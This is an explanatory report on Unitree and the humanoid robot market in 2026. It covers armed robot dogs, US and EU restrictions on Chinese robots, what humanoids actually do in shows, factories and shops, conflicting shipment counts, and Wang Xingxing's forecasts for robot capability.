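In October 2022, Unitree signed an open letter with Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers. The companies pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to check customers' intended uses when possible. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence, and the letter set no penalty for breaking the pledge.

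Armed robots built on Unitree's machines had appeared even before the pledge, and they kept appearing afterwards:

- In August 2022, Unitree distanced itself from a Russian report that showed a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher.
- In September 2023, US Marines mounted an anti-tank rocket launcher on a Go1 during training in California.
- In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back during a joint exercise with Cambodia.

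Unitree responded to the 2024 footage by saying that it does not sell to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. That could be true even though the PLA had the robot, because Unitree sells robot dogs openly and an army can buy them through a dealer. The footage is good evidence that armies find these machines useful, but only weak evidence that Unitree sold to the PLA directly. A pledge not to sell to an army can achieve little once a company has sold thousands of robots, and the Marines' test shows that a buyer can arm one without the manufacturer's help.

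*How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on advances in four-legged movement that the US Army Research Laboratory and other military programmes had funded. A former US defence technology official and three leading researchers on the project told Martina about the connection. One of them, Gavin Kenneally, formerly of the University of Pennsylvania, said that the work became "basically, the first Unitree robot that had any kind of scale".

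All of these cases involve robot dogs. A robot dog can carry a weapon on its back and stay steady on four legs, while a G1's arm can hold only two to three kilograms, less than most loaded rifles weigh. Larger humanoids will have fewer of these limits. Unitree already promotes the H2-X for security work. If Unitree sells the H2-X to police forces or guards, the company may have to decide how much force its pledge allows.

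The skills shown in WuBOT have some military value. A robot that stays upright when someone pulls on its staff would also cope better with rough ground, and a group that can change formation at a run could move supplies. But the robots did not search for targets or decide whom to strike during the routine.

### Dependence on Chinese robots

Barclays estimated that Chinese companies accounted for about 85 percent of the humanoids deployed worldwide in 2025, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The research firm Omdia estimated worldwide shipments at around 15,000. Unitree and AgiBot shipped more than 5,000 each, or at least two thirds of the total between them. Tesla and Figure AI, two of the best-known American makers, each shipped a few hundred at most.

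Price is one reason. Martina puts the price of Unitree's Go2 robot dog at $1,600, whereas Boston Dynamics launched its Spot at $74,500. The two are not equivalent, since Spot is a larger machine for industrial use, but the Go2 would still appeal to a university that wants ten robots for its students.

American officials and companies worry that cheap imports could keep American manufacturers from growing large enough to compete, and that China could cut off supplies once other countries depend on them. China's new export licences for some legged robots make a cut-off more plausible because they give the government a way to block sales abroad.

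Replacing finished robots would not end the dependence on China, because American manufacturers also buy Chinese parts. Сизов (2026) reports in *Пентагон заявляє, що Alibaba, Baidu, BYD та Unitree підтримують китайську армію* that the Pentagon lists Hesai and RoboSense, two large Chinese makers of lidar sensors, among companies it says support China's military.

Cutting off Chinese robots would also harm American research. In June 2026, the American chipmaker Nvidia presented a humanoid reference design that uses a Unitree body and that other developers can build on. Its researchers had earlier tested the SONIC control policy on a G1. Lian Jye Su of Omdia told the Associated Press that a ban could hurt such collaborations. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, expected a ban to shield American developers from price competition without slowing China much, since it has a large manufacturing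 base and other export markets.

### What governments have done

The main American measures began before the gala and sped up in the summer of 2026.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House committee on China asks three agencies to investigate Unitree | Two of the three have since acted on Chinese robots |
| September 2025 | Commerce Department opens an import investigation into robotics and industrial machinery | Covers all countries and can lead to tariffs |
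| 8 June 2026 | Pentagon names Unitree as a Chinese military company | Ban on direct defence contracts since 30 June |
| 22 July 2026 | House passes a defence bill that bars the military from using Chinese humanoids | Not law by mid-October |
| July 2026 | House subcommittee holds a hearing on the GUARD Act, which could ban commercial sales | A separate bill, with its main idea left out of the defence bill |
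| 28 July 2026 | Federal Communications Commission stops approving new foreign-made robots | In effect, with exemptions |

In its 2025 letter, the committee asked about Unitree's alleged ties to the PLA. The Pentagon later added the company to its list of 188 companies, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026). Сизов reports that this update had appeared briefly in February before officials withdrew it without explanation. The gala was also in February, but compiling such a list takes much longer than a few days, so the performance is unlikely to have prompted the update.

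A company can be on the list without making weapons, because the law also covers contributors to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Listing bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with a company, as Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) explains, but it does not stop Americans from buying a G1. Beijing called the list "discriminatory", according to The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026).

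The narrowest proposed ban on Chinese humanoids has advanced furthest in Congress. Section 163 of the House defence bill would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran, reports Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. As of mid-October, only a committee had passed the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A separate bill from March 2026, the American Security Robotics Act, would extend a similar ban to the rest of the federal government.

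The GUARD Act goes much further and would have the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consider Chinese humanoids and robot dogs for its Covered List, a register of equipment the government deems a threat to national security. Listing them under the act would take away their wireless licences and effectively end their sale in the United States. On 4 June, two days after the robots first appeared on "America's Got Talent", IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026) reported that a bipartisan group had introduced a bill that could ban Chinese robots from the American market. This was presumably the GUARD Act, though Chen dates its introduction to the previous summer.

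On 27 July, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a finding that foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" pose an unacceptable risk. The category covers mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs. The law then required the FCC to add these devices to its Covered List, which it did the next day, before Congress had acted. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and a device on the list can't get a new approval.

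The FCC's rule is narrower than headlines about a ban on foreign humanoids suggest. Shops can still import and sell models the agency has already approved, and owners can keep using the robots they have (FCC, 2026). The rule doesn't affect purchases by the federal government, a gap that the bills in Congress would partly fill. Manufacturers can also apply to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, for an exemption.

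The G1s could therefore appear on American television in September, six weeks after the FCC's decision. Unitree warned investors that its future models might be unable to enter the American market but said that its main existing products remained approved (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). The rule will hurt Unitree more the longer it lasts, because the company brings out several robots a year and can't keep selling the same models forever.

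The most relevant European law is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with a digital connection, including robots, from manufacturers in any country. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, they must also design their products securely and fix flaws throughout a support period. Omdia told the Associated Press that China sees Europe as a key market for humanoids, so these rules will matter more to Unitree if its American sales shrink.

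In Asia, the dispute has been sharpest in Taiwan, which already restricts Chinese information technology in government offices. In August 2025, critics in Taipei objected when the city tested a patrol robot dog built on a Unitree machine.

### Would the concerns remain if the robots were American?

The security flaws would be just as serious in an American robot. A buyer in any country would want to know that a stranger nearby could take control of the machine, or that it was sending out data without notice. These flaws are the strongest case against Unitree's robots because other researchers can test the claims and the company acknowledged that it had problems to fix.

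The concern about Chinese intelligence and supply depends on where Unitree is based, but it has a real basis in China's intelligence law and export controls. It applies equally to a Chinese manufacturer with excellent security, so better software would not remove it. The Pentagon's listing falls mainly under this concern, although the footage of armed robot dogs gives the listing some support.

The fear of a robot uprising would be the same whoever built the robots, and neither the gala nor the published security flaws are evidence that one is likely. In every documented case of an armed Unitree robot, people had mounted the weapon. The more realistic danger is that someone will use a robot to do harm or hijack another person's robot.

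The FCC's rule fits the documented flaws poorly. The FCC (2026) quotes the agencies' warning that attackers could use robots to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer" the machines. Researchers had demonstrated such a takeover on the G1, yet the G1 stays on sale while a new and possibly safer model needs an exemption. The rule also covers robots from allied countries, because it is based on where a robot is produced, not which company makes it. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* observes that the rule names no country but is widely understood to target China.

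The rule makes more sense as a way to limit dependence, the agencies' other stated reason. It prevents new foreign models from replacing old ones and gives American manufacturers time to catch up. The FCC had already restricted foreign drones in December 2025 and foreign routers in March 2026, so the robot rule extended an existing campaign.

G1 owners in the United States also need Unitree to keep fixing the robot's software. According to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, the FCC will allow updates, including those that fix vulnerabilities, to approved robots until at least 1 January 2029. If the FCC let that permission lapse, robots already in American laboratories would keep any flaws found later. Updates also carry a risk, because a manufacturer that can repair a robot remotely can also change what it does. Independent testing of each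 update would reduce that risk, but the FCC's rule doesn't require it.

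## From stage to factory and home: what humanoids do in practice

Few people relied on humanoids in 2026, though American officials worry about depending on Chinese ones. Most of the humanoids shipped that year went to entertainers, universities and centres that collect training data. Factories, warehouses and shops took a smaller share, and one that did housework was still a novelty.

### Why a flip transfers poorly to work

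In a flip, the robot mainly has to control its own body. Engineers know a G1's weight, shape and motor strength almost exactly, so they can simulate it well. Useful work depends just as much on other objects, such as a bag that sags when lifted or a drawer that sticks. Nobody can measure every such object in advance, and cloth and cables are much harder to simulate than a robot's rigid limbs.

Motion tracking is also a poor fit for most chores. It rewards a robot for staying close to a recording, but no single recording shows the right way to fold a shirt, because the shirt starts in a different heap each time. The robot has to judge by sight or touch whether the shirt is getting flatter.

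Work also often needs more precision than martial arts. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *2026世界机器人大会 专题*, report what company founders said at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August. Wang Xingxing said that current AI models can more or less carry out an instruction to move or assemble things, but miss by a few millimetres or centimetres. Gao Jiyang, who runs the robot maker Galaxea, said the industry could work reliably to the centimetre but not yet to the millimetre. Centimetre accuracy is enough to put a box on a shelf, but not to push a plug into a socket.

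People get round this by touch, feeling the plug catch on the rim and shifting it slightly. A robot with no feeling in its fingers has to be accurate from the start. Galbot's founder, Wang He, told 陈 and colleagues that many five-fingered robot hands still work like a big clamp, which can hold an object and pass it to someone but can't turn it between the fingers. The robots in WuBOT mostly needed a good clamp-like grip to hold a staff.

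The gala stage had its own difficulties, but Unitree could rehearse under those conditions, and the music and the children's moves came at the same points every time. Nearly 50 engineers spent more than two months on site preparing about five minutes of movement, which is roughly eight years of work for one engineer. A warehouse could not afford that much preparation each time a supplier changed its packaging.

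At the August conference, Wang said that with enough data and this kind of special training, many AI models succeed almost 100 percent of the time in a fixed setting, but that the success rate drops very noticeably when the objects or surroundings change. He gave no figures for the drop. He thinks the problem is worse for robots than for chatbots because a chatbot's input is exact, while every measurement and movement a robot makes contains a small error.

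### Twenty steps in a row

Most jobs also consist of many steps. To pack an order, a robot may have to find an item, grasp it, turn it to read the label, place it in a box, and repeat this for the next item. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability for 20 steps. In the last column, the robot may retry each failed step once.

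| Success rate per step | All 20 steps succeed | With one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | almost 100% |

If each step of a 20-step job succeeded as often as the flips in the *OmniXtreme* study (96.4 percent), a robot would finish the job less than half the time.

If the job takes two minutes, a robot attempts it 240 times in an eight-hour shift. At 99 percent per step and with no retries, it fails 44 times, or once every 11 minutes, so someone has to stay nearby to sort out each failure. At 95 percent, it fails about every three minutes and saves little or no labor compared with having that person do the packing.

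Being able to retry a failed step makes a big difference, and a robot can't do that partway through a flip. But it can retry only if it notices the failure and the failure can be undone. It can pick up a dropped box of tablets, for example, but it can't repair a broken egg. So a robot that checks its work well can be more useful than one with a slightly better grip.

Gao said that dozens of robots practising a job together by reinforcement learning could raise the success rate for the whole job to 99.9 percent. The robot in the example would then need help about once every four shifts. His company sells such robots, and the figure presumably applies only to jobs the robots have practised.

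### The argument that movement comes first

Wang told Cheng that strong movement is a "necessary prerequisite" for useful work, which is his reply to people who would rather see a robot work than fight. He said Unitree would improve its robots' mobility first and their intelligence afterwards. Even an intelligent robot can't carry boxes through a busy warehouse if it falls over when someone bumps into it.

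Zhong Xinlong, the researcher who called WuBOT a demanding test for industrial and emergency work, makes a similar argument. The case is strongest for rescue, where a robot may have to cross rubble, climb stairs and get up after a fall. Some evidence also comes from outside the theatre. CnTechPost's *Unitree founder expects up to 20,000 humanoid robot shipments this year* (2026) reports that in early February 2026 a G1 took more than 130,000 steps across snowfields in Xinjiang at −47.4 °C, using satellite navigation. That was a better test of endurance than five minutes on stage, although the robot only had to walk.

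However, a lot of work doesn't need legs. Galbot's S1, a robot for heavy loads in factories and warehouses, has two arms on a wheeled base, and so does the Galaxea robot that packed orders at the August conference. A wheeled robot can't do a backflip or climb stairs, but work on a flat factory floor hardly requires that. It stays upright without active balancing and can use all its computing power to control its hands.

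Liu Shaoshan, the embodied intelligence researcher in Shenzhen, told 陈 and colleagues that most of the value of human work comes from handling things, so the next real advance would be a better hand, not another display of whole-body movement. The hand's sense of touch, its control of force and the robot's decisions would have to work together reliably and at low cost. He also said that a show can prove a robot can do something, but an employer wants to know whether the robot is worth using for years.

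Goldman Sachs judged that the gala robots' real AI ability was still unproven. That is fair to WuBOT, because nothing in the routine required a robot to recognize an unfamiliar object or plan a task. It is less fair to Galbot's robot, which had to handle broken glass and clothes.

Zhong doesn't think movement is enough either. He said robots would need better AI models, better perception in open surroundings and more reliable engineering before they could take a spoken request in an unfamiliar home and work out the steps. So the two sides mostly disagree about the order of the work. Unitree's order has a commercial advantage, because people will pay to watch a robot move before it can do anything else.

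### Unitree's customers

Unitree's humanoid sales grew from five in 2023 to 412 in 2024 and 5,215 in 2025. The 2023 figure comes from subtracting the other two from the three-year total of 5,632, which China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) attributes to the prospectus for the company's share listing.

Unitree's humanoids brought in 868 million yuan in 2025, overtaking its robot dogs, which brought in 698 million (Zhang, 2026, *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*). The average price of a humanoid fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 167,600 in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. The 2025 average is still well above the G1's launch price of 99,000 yuan, probably because many buyers chose the more expensive research version.

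Most of the buyers were researchers. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*, breaks down the revenue from humanoids in the first nine months of 2025:

- 73.6 percent came from research and education.
- 17.4 percent came from commercial consumption, such as demonstrations and displays.
- The remaining 9 percent covers everything else, including industry.

Laboratories tolerate a robot's shortcomings more than most customers do, because they buy it to find out what it can't do yet and have their own programmers to repair the software. A factory manager wants a machine that works on the first day. Sales to laboratories are therefore good evidence that the G1 is a good research tool, but they don't show that it would be worth its cost in a factory. For one thing, its arms are too weak to lift many parcels and parts.

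Wang expected to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids in 2026. Unitree had shipped more than 7,000 by the end of June, 31 percent of the world total, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months. If Unitree kept its share, it had shipped about 12,000 by the end of September. It has therefore probably already reached Wang's minimum of 10,000, but 20,000 looks out of reach.

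Revenue has not kept pace with these numbers. At the 2025 average price, 7,000 humanoids would have brought in about 1.17 billion yuan, but Unitree's total revenue for the half-year, including robot dogs, was only about 1.15 billion, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Either the average price has fallen sharply, or Counterpoint's count is too high or includes robots Unitree had not yet booked as sales. A falling price is plausible, since Unitree now sells a small humanoid, the R1, from 29,900 yuan.

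### Why the rankings of makers differ

Both Unitree and AgiBot have a claim to be the largest humanoid maker of 2025. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids, which would put it first. But CGTN reported in January 2026 that Omdia had ranked AgiBot first and put Unitree's shipments at only 4,200. By June, Omdia was crediting both companies with more than 5,000 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*).

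According to its own documents, Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 but sold 5,215. The difference of about 300 could be robots that were in transit to customers at the end of the year, or on loan. AgiBot's figure was just over 5,100, so Unitree had a clear lead if shipments are counted but a negligible one if sales are.

The counts for the first half of 2026 differ much more.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree |
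|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 worldwide | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | more than 22,000 worldwide | 9,700 | more than 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide | more than 8,600 | |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | more than 30,000 from Chinese makers | | |
| Chinese industry report at the August conference | more than 40,000 from China | | |

TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the lowest shipment count, and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives IDC's count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the Chinese alliance counted more robots from China alone than Western firms counted worldwide. The highest figure comes from a Chinese industry body, which has an interest in reporting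 a large number.

Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a humanoid. Counterpoint includes Galbot among the leading makers even though some of its robots have wheels, and another research firm might exclude wheeled robots. Firms might also differ on whether to count small, cheap robots for schools.

The definition of a shipment also differs. Morgan Stanley's forecast of about 28,000 sales in China in 2026 covers only sales to outside customers, according to an article republished by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). It leaves out prototypes, trials and robots that companies use themselves. AgiBot runs its own rental and data businesses, so a broader definition could favour it.

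IDC puts China's share of the world total at 77.9 percent, while Smart Analytics Global puts Chinese makers' share at more than 97 percent. IDC probably counted the robots that went to customers in China. If its figure also referred to makers, foreign companies would have shipped about 5,500 humanoids in six months, which is hard to reconcile with the American makers' small output.

For the first half of 2026, all three firms that ranked the makers put AgiBot first. The exact totals are much less certain.

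### Performances, rentals and robots that train other robots

The market researchers agree better on what people do with the robots. IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85 percent of deployments in 2025. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 uses slightly different categories:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
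| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | more than 60% |
| Service and guidance | about 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% |

Morgan Stanley's figure for the same period was similar, with about 65 percent going to entertainment, education, research and data collection. Based on Counterpoint's shares, about 2,900 humanoids went to factories and 1,100 to warehouses in six months. That is several times more than a handful of pilot projects would use, but still a small number for a country with as many factories as China.

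TechNode reports that more than 70 percent of humanoids go to industrial and commercial uses, which seems to contradict this. Both can be true if "commercial" includes entertainment, since a firm that hires out dancing robots for shop openings is a commercial customer.

Entertainment was the largest source of humanoid robot revenue in 2025, at 26 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. Counterpoint also credits the gala with raising public attention. Many of the robots used in entertainment belong to rental companies. AgiBot's X2, a small humanoid, is especially common in China's rental market for performances, and AgiBot also backs a rental service, Sharebot.

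Most show organizers want a robot only for an afternoon, so renting suits them. If a company buys a basic G1 for 99,000 yuan and charges a hypothetical 2,000 yuan a day, it recovers the price after 50 one-day bookings. The robot needs to work for only a few minutes at a time, an operator can come with it, and the audience may enjoy watching it fall as much as watching it land a flip. A robot that earns a fraction of a yuan for each box it packs would have to pack hundreds of thousands of boxes to recover the same price.

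This market is vulnerable because a show can lose its appeal, as Wang has said of the robot fights. Booking prices will probably fall as more companies own the same machines, and a rental company that bought at the market's peak may not get its money back.

Data production accounted for another 22 percent of revenue in 2025. Engineers train dancing robots on large collections of recorded human movement, but most chores have no equivalent collection. Companies therefore pay people to guide robots through tasks thousands of times, and use the recordings to train AI models. China had more than 70 robot training grounds by June 2026, and another 46 were under construction or planned, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). Leju Robotics, which shipped 650 humanoids in the first half of the year, supplies several such centres.

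The robots at the training grounds are working, in a sense, by producing data meant to improve later robots. The training grounds will have been a sensible investment if that data leads to machines that can do useful jobs. Otherwise, the demand they create, already a large part of the market, will disappear.

Government demand adds to the uncertainty. Morgan Stanley told Chan that orders in China came to more than 2 billion yuan in 2025, and that many came from state-owned enterprises, for use in power plants and data centres or for entertainment. A state-owned power company may buy a humanoid because it saves money or because the leadership wants a humanoid industry, and we can't tell which from the order alone.

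### Factories and warehouses

UBTech has focused on factories more than the other large humanoid makers have. It delivered about a thousand humanoids in the first half of 2026, mostly to car and consumer electronics manufacturers. It now expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026, up from an earlier forecast of 2,000 to 3,000. At the August conference, about ten UBTech robots showed how they would divide up warehouse work, with some lifting and stacking boxes while others sorted goods, according to People's Daily's *Robot conference spotlights commercial push for China's robot sector* (2026). This was a demonstration, and the company had presumably chosen the boxes.

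AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer Technology, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson Electronics, which makes car parts. Counterpoint does not give the number of robots or their output. Galbot announced in March that it had successfully tested robots on production lines at the battery maker CATL. Galaxea is working with the online retailer JD.com on sorting goods and stocking shelves.

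Unitree is further behind in factories than its fame suggests. Since 2024, it has promoted humanoids to car factories for production, assembly and carrying materials, but Wang told Cheng on gala night that none of this had led to mass deployment. He said that efficiency compared with people is what counts in a factory, and that in many cases no robot in the world can yet beat human workers. Six months later, he told the August conference that Unitree was "lagging behind" in applying AI models to real work, as reported by Baptista, Park and Chen in *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*.

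The American makers ship far fewer robots and are harder to judge. Chan reports that American and Japanese start-ups are also struggling to find industrial buyers. A few hundred robots on assembly lines could do more useful work than thousands that dance, but shipment figures don't show whether they do.

Very little of this comes with figures for speed. Gao estimates that the industry's robots work at 70 to 80 percent of human efficiency. Baptista and colleagues report more cautiously that humanoids are less efficient than people in most applications. At Gao's rate, a robot needs 10 to 11.5 hours to do what a person does in eight. It can make up the difference by working at night, although a G1 runs for only about two hours on a battery.

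Morgan Stanley puts the average price of a humanoid in 2025 at 46,000 dollars. If the robot lasts three years and works eight hours a day for 300 days a year, it costs about 6.40 dollars an hour. At three quarters of human speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost about 8.50 dollars. Running the robot for two shifts a day would halve that, if it still lasted three years. These estimates exclude electricity, repairs and the wages of the person who sorts out failures. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, calls Chinese humanoids "far too expensive for widespread deployment", even though they are cheaper than foreign ones.

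Humanoids also have to compete with other machines. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Chan that industry and logistics are the most likely markets, but that many factories already have robotic arms for repetitive work. An arm bolted to the floor doesn't fall over or need a battery. That leaves humanoids with jobs that change too often for a fixed machine, which are also the jobs where a robot's success rate drops most.

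The longer a robot takes to learn a job, the less often that job can change. Gao said that after general training, a robot needs about 10 more hours of training for one long task, and that the industry might cut this to one hour in 2027. Ten hours matters little to a factory that will make the same phone for a year, but it is too long for a small workshop that starts a new product every morning.

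### Shops, parks and streets

Galbot has one of the clearest examples of a robot doing a real job in public. It says its robots pick medicines in nearly 100 pharmacies in more than 10 Chinese cities. It works with the delivery company Meituan, so some of the customers are presumably ordering from home. A pharmacy suits a robot unusually well and has some of the advantages of a stage. The boxes are rigid and clearly labelled, each has its place on a shelf, and the robot can usually try again if it drops one. Galbot has not said how often staff have to step in.

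People's Daily's *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026) describes a booth at the August conference with more than 30 screens showing live video of robots at work in different Chinese cities, including one in a traffic police uniform at a junction, one in a car dealership and one on patrol. Live video is better evidence than an edited film because viewers would have seen a robot fall, but it can't show whether drivers needed the robot as well as the traffic lights.

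Other jobs are part work and part entertainment. A hotel gets some publicity from a robot in its lobby even if the robot is slower than a porter. An AgiBot robot demonstrated a tea ceremony at a theme park in Zhuhai, in southern China. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, told Chan that it had about 1,000 orders from customers including coffee chains and hotels, but it had built only a few hundred robots by June.

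Robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other public places are the fastest-growing part of the market. Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids worldwide between July and September 2026, up from an average of about 11,000 a quarter in the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint's figures in Eastmoney. Public-service robots accounted for most of the increase. Wang had predicted something similar on gala night, saying that guided tours and fairly fixed industrial settings could produce solid results in 2026 or 2027. For now, humanoids are spreading mainly to places where, as on a stage, they follow a known route and are there partly to be looked at.

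### Homes

Homes have almost none of these advantages. Each has different furniture, objects move every day, and a toddler or a dog may be underfoot. Wang told Cheng that Unitree can program a robot to work well in one environment but can't write a separate program for every household.

Gao's training time shows the size of the problem. If a robot had to learn 30 household tasks in each new home at 10 hours each, it would need 300 hours of training before it was fully useful. Even at one hour per task, training would take 30 hours, most of a working week. A home robot therefore has to do nearly everything with skills it learned elsewhere, and nobody has yet shown that a robot can do this reliably.

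In 2026, a cleaning service in Beijing offered a helper robot that could line up shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags, and sent a human cleaner with it. Yang Ning, who makes social media content, tried the robot and called it "amazing" to watch, but found it not very efficient and too big for a small home.

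## Wang Xingxing's comparison with a ten-year-old child, and his forecasts

A week after the gala, news sites were reporting that Wang Xingxing had put robots at the level of a ten-year-old child. According to TechNode, he was describing the current level of robotics technology, and he said large-scale commercial use was three to five years away, or ten at most. BB.LV's *The Level of Development of Humanoid Robots Assessed* (2026) also reports that he spoke of "robotics", but its opening line applies the comparison to humanoid robots, which could imply that a G1 has the mind of a child. Neither report gives the question he was answering, so he may have only agreed to an interviewer's comparison, which would commit him to less than if he had thought of it himself.

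According to TechNode, Wang named three obstacles. AI models for robots generalize poorly, so they often fail with new objects and places. Factories produce too many faulty core components. Robots also have few standard uses, so a maker has to do new engineering for almost every kind of customer.

### Robots and children, ability by ability

The comparison describes the robots themselves poorly, because how they compare with a ten-year-old depends on which ability is being considered. The figures for children in the table are rough.

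| Ability | Robots in 2026 | An ordinary ten-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobatics | Backflips, airflares and a flip off a wall | Perhaps a cartwheel |
| Sprinting | G1: up to 4 m/s at the gala, by Unitree's figure; Tiangong Ultra: 11.6 m/s over 100 m | 5 to 6 m/s |
| General knowledge | Broader than any person's, if the robot runs a model such as GPT-6 | A few years of school |
| Unfamiliar objects | Success drops sharply when the object changes | Rarely a problem |
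| A request in a strange home | Often fails | Usually manages |
| Learning a new chore | About 10 hours of extra training for one long task | Often one demonstration |

The robots' lead in acrobatics comes from a huge amount of practice. At two seconds each, the 300 million simulated trials in the earlier example equal 19 years of non-stop practice at the launched flip. A ten-year-old has been awake for about 50,000 hours, less than a third as long, and has learned to walk, talk, read and tie shoelaces in that time.

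According to *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来* (高, 2026), the errors of a few millimetres that Wang described in August often make a robot fail to grasp an object even when its vision shows that it is about to succeed. Most babies can pick up a crumb between thumb and finger by about their first birthday. By about age eight, children adjust their grip to an object's weight nearly as well as adults do.

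Children also start following instructions and copying other people long before the age of ten. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, most children can follow a two-step instruction, such as putting down a toy and closing the door, at two and a half. In a 1988 experiment, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old babies how to switch on a light panel by touching it with the forehead. They watched for less than a minute, and most of them did it a week later. A robot with a good language model would understand a two-step instruction better than a toddler, but would be much less likely to carry it out in a house it has never seen.

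A single age is a fair summary of a child's abilities because they tend to develop together. If a child reads like a ten-year-old, you can guess fairly well how that child counts, climbs stairs and pours milk. You can't guess a robot's other abilities from its backflip. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it was easier to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. Engineers have since solved much of the movement problem, but robots' hands still lag well behind.

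### The age of an industry

The comparison makes more sense if Wang meant the maturity of the technology and the business around it. Two of his three obstacles, the faulty components and the lack of standard uses, concern how companies make and sell robots. He also discussed commercial use immediately after making the comparison. On this reading, robotics is past its earliest stage but not ready for full-time work. Its age in the comparison would be 13 to 15 after his forecast of three to five years, and 20 at his limit of ten years.

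Unitree's prospectus fits this reading, since it describes the field as being in a fast-developing "starting stage". It also mentions that the company turned ten in 2026, though nothing shows that Wang had the anniversary in mind.

The metaphor is still limited as a forecast because technology, unlike a child, doesn't develop on a known schedule. It can stall for years or improve suddenly.

### Wang's forecasts from June 2025 to October 2026

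Wang's longer series of forecasts is about a "ChatGPT moment" for embodied intelligence, a turning point like the one chatbots reached when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The February forecast in the table is instead about large-scale use, which would normally come after a technical breakthrough.

| Date | What he forecast | When | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Robots that tidy rooms or deliver items, in businesses and homes | 1–2 years | 2026–27 |
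| August 2025 | A robot that hands a bottle of water to someone in a crowd, in an unfamiliar place | 1–5 years | 2026–30 |
| November 2025 | About 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar everyday setting | The next year or the year after | 2026–27 |
| February 2026 | Large-scale commercial use | 3–5 years, 10 at most | 2029–31, 2036 at the latest |
| March 2026 | 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings | 2–3 years | 2028–29 |
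| July 2026 | Robots that can start work directly in most unfamiliar settings | 2–3 years | 2028–29 |
| 20 August 2026 | About 80% of everyday tasks in any unfamiliar place | 2–3 years at the fastest, 5–10 at the slowest | 2028–29, or 2031–36 |
| 12 October 2026 | 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings | Possibly 1–2 years | 2027–28 |
| 22 October 2026 | The "ChatGPT moment" | 1–2 or 2–3 years | 2027–29 |

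In August 2025, Wang Xingxing forecast that the robotics industry's "ChatGPT moment" could arrive in as little as a year, and by 2030 at the latest (Liu and Qiao, 2025, *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*). By August 2026, he had moved the latest date to 2036, and in October 2026 the earliest date was still a year away.

Press accounts disagree about how far his forecast had shifted. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts the August 2026 forecast with a limit of five years from 2025, while The Next Web's *Unitree's founder says robots are nearing a 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) says that in 2025 he was talking about two years. The five years come from August 2025, and the two years match what he said in November, though that was more a hope than a prediction. In the Hangzhou government's *We have been advancing robots that 'truly work,' says Unitree Robotics founder* (2025),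 he hopes that Unitree or another laboratory will reach that point, admits that AI models for robots have progressed slightly more slowly than he had imagined, and says that some developers may succeed by luck.

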